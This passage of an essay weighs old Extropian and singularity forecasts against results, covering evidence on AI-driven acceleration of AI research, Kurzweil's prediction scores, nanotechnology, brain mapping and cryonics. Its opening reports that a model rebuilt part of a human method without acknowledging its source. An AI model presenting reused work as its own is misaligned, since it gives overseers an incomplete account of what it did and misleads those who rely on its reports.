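Newer models still failed to match the human result, though they had probably seen the method in their training data, so ideas can't be the only bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method, without acknowledging its source. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to make a similar distinction between research tasks that a computer can check and open-ended research.

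Google DeepMind's statements seem to conflict on how much AI helps human researchers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, while about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

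Part of the conflict is over definitions. Kavukcuoglu's "recursive self-improvement" covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas in Good's argument the machine does the designing. Both statements could also be nearly true, because faster programming speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant programming would only double the pace. If programming takes a fifth of the time, the same help speeds up the whole job by about a fifth, which would be hard to see in a laboratory's results.

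The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR spent part of the autumn examining the company's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase.

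Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that METR could publish. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. That is a large gain from one model to another, but AI does best on tasks like this one, where results can be checked.

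These results have led some forecasters to move their dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. In August the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. If they are right, Vinge's deadline of 2030 will look fairly accurate.

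Their milestone is also roughly where Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation begins, since it assumed that computers do all the research. People still do a large part of the work, so the feedback is real but limited, as it was when engineers used each generation of chips to lay out the next. Hanson's old question about how much harder each improvement gets is still open, and the companies hold most of the figures that researchers might use to answer it.

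### Whether society changed as described

AI spread much faster than most inventions. According to More, ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release in late 2022 and 300 million weekly users two years later. Yet people still work for wages, grow old and save for retirement. No one has driven down the price of contracts by copying lawyers, and no one can buy a robot and tell it to earn a living.

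Most of these predictions were conditional, though. Vinge thought the human era would end shortly after greater-than-human intelligence appeared, and Hanson expected wages to fall after the first upload. Neither greater-than-human intelligence nor an upload has appeared, so their predictions remain untested. The scenario in which a program took over a basement laboratory on 8 January 2008 did not happen on that date.

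So far the change looks more like the surge that More predicted in 1998. Machines gained one ability after another over several years, and companies sold each new version to customers who had to work out how to use it. This only weakly supports his view, because he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen once machines reached human level.

### Three scores for Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than anyone else in the table, and graders have given him very different marks. His admirers often repeat a count in which 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. A software engineer checked the Wikipedia list often cited to support that figure and scored the list at 7%.

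Volunteers from Less Wrong graded the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-step scale from true to false. They judged about 30% plainly true and about a third plainly false, with the rest in between.

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly graders interpret the predictions. They differ, for example, on whether a prediction that comes true two years late counts as correct. Kurzweil had expected people to carry about a dozen computers on their bodies, and he defended this by counting every processor core in a device as a separate computer, though most people would call a phone one computer.

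A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be intelligent but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the roads had not changed. Similarly, a forecaster who expects faster chips can make one prediction about them or a dozen, and the dozen will mostly succeed or fail together.

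None of the three scores shows how well anyone else would have done. A fairer test would have been to ask other people in 1999 which of the predictions they accepted, and then compare their record with his. Without that comparison, a prediction that China would become a powerful economic player counts as much as one about speech recognition.

The pattern in his errors is more useful than any of the percentages. He was generally better at predicting software than hardware or biology, even though his method was based on hardware. For 2019, he expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, which did not arrive, and good machine translation and speech recognition, which did, though only just in time.

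The contrast with machine intelligence is clearest in life extension. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he expected to reach the one-year mark in 2029, 18 years later than he had forecast in 2001. His date for human-level machine intelligence has remained 2029 since 1999.

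### Assemblers, brain maps and frozen patients

Nobody has built an assembler. David Krieger's guess of 20 or 25 years, made in the 1990s, expired by 2023 at the latest. The common guess that Bostrom reported in 2003 runs to 2028, and Drexler's fifty years end in 2036. Smalley's forecast that it would never happen still stands.

The first step in Drexler's plan, designing proteins that fold into a chosen shape, has gone very well. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, for AlphaFold, a program that predicts how a chain of amino acids will fold. DeepMind had earlier built the program that beat the best Go players, so Frederick Blattner's hunch in the 1980s that chess programs offered a clue to solving protein folding now looks perceptive.

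AI came first in that part of the loop and helped design molecules, while nanotechnology has not supplied the computers that Minsky imagined. The later steps have not happened yet. Designed proteins work in water, as natural ones do, and no one has yet given a general answer to Smalley's question about what chemistry would take over without it.

Brain mapping has advanced steadily. When Merkle wrote in 1989, researchers had reconstructed the nervous system of a worm, which has 338 cells. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The increase is about 400 times, or one doubling every four years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 620,000 times as many as the fly's, and at the same pace its map would be ready in about 2100.

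The pace of mapping could easily increase. Tracing cells by eye was the bottleneck in 1989. Software now does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes, which is the improvement Merkle had hoped for. But an upload requires more than a map. Simulations based on the fly's wiring correctly predict some of its responses to taste, and nobody has come close to doing the same for a person.

Hanson expected uploads before intelligent programs, and that order looks wrong because researchers built mind-like programs before anyone had copied even a mouse's brain. He was right that such a program might come before any understanding of minds. Researchers built them by training, which, like copying, doesn't require explaining how the finished system produces a thought.

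No one has revived a cryonics patient, though the forecast never set a date for revival. Doctors do not offer freezing as standard care. According to More, thousands of people have made arrangements to be frozen. He and Prisco also discussed promising recent work on preserving brains in very fine detail, which could improve the chance that a patient's information survives but does not bring revival any nearer.

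### What members make of their own record

In a conversation, More and Prisco agreed that the Extropians were right about some things that few others noticed. They recalled that people on the mailing list discussed cryptocurrency and smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out automatically) long before either became common. Neither prediction depended on machine intelligence, and both came from the part of the movement that cared most about markets and privacy.

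Prisco is now more hopeful about machine intelligence than his friend Max More, the reverse of their earlier positions. More expects new technology to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and he doubts that today's kind of model will solve a problem like ageing in the near future.

Some of his reasons have held up better than others. In his December 2024 essay, he named mathematics and "genuinely new ideas" as two weaknesses of AI and thought that fixing them would require a different approach. Mathematics is no longer a weakness. His view on new ideas still has some support. For instance, Epoch's two models had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time and mostly rearranged existing knowledge.

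Their plans for their own deaths follow from what they expect. More regards biostasis, his preferred word for cryonics, as a "Plan A" that anyone interested in the future should have, because the biological breakthroughs may not come in time for his generation. In May 2024 he devoted an issue of his newsletter to how people should think about the probability of revival. Prisco says he hasn't signed up because he can't afford it. He is more interested in "soft uploading", which means keeping such detailed digital records of a life that a superintelligence might one day reconstruct the person from them. Relying on this requires being fairly confident that superintelligence will arrive.

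More has also seen a boom end. After the optimism of the late 1990s, he writes, "things fell apart". Internet stocks crashed and regulators approved fewer new drugs each year. At the end of 2024, with AI, reusable rockets and gene editing all advancing, he wrote hopefully that the 2020s could be something like the 1990s.
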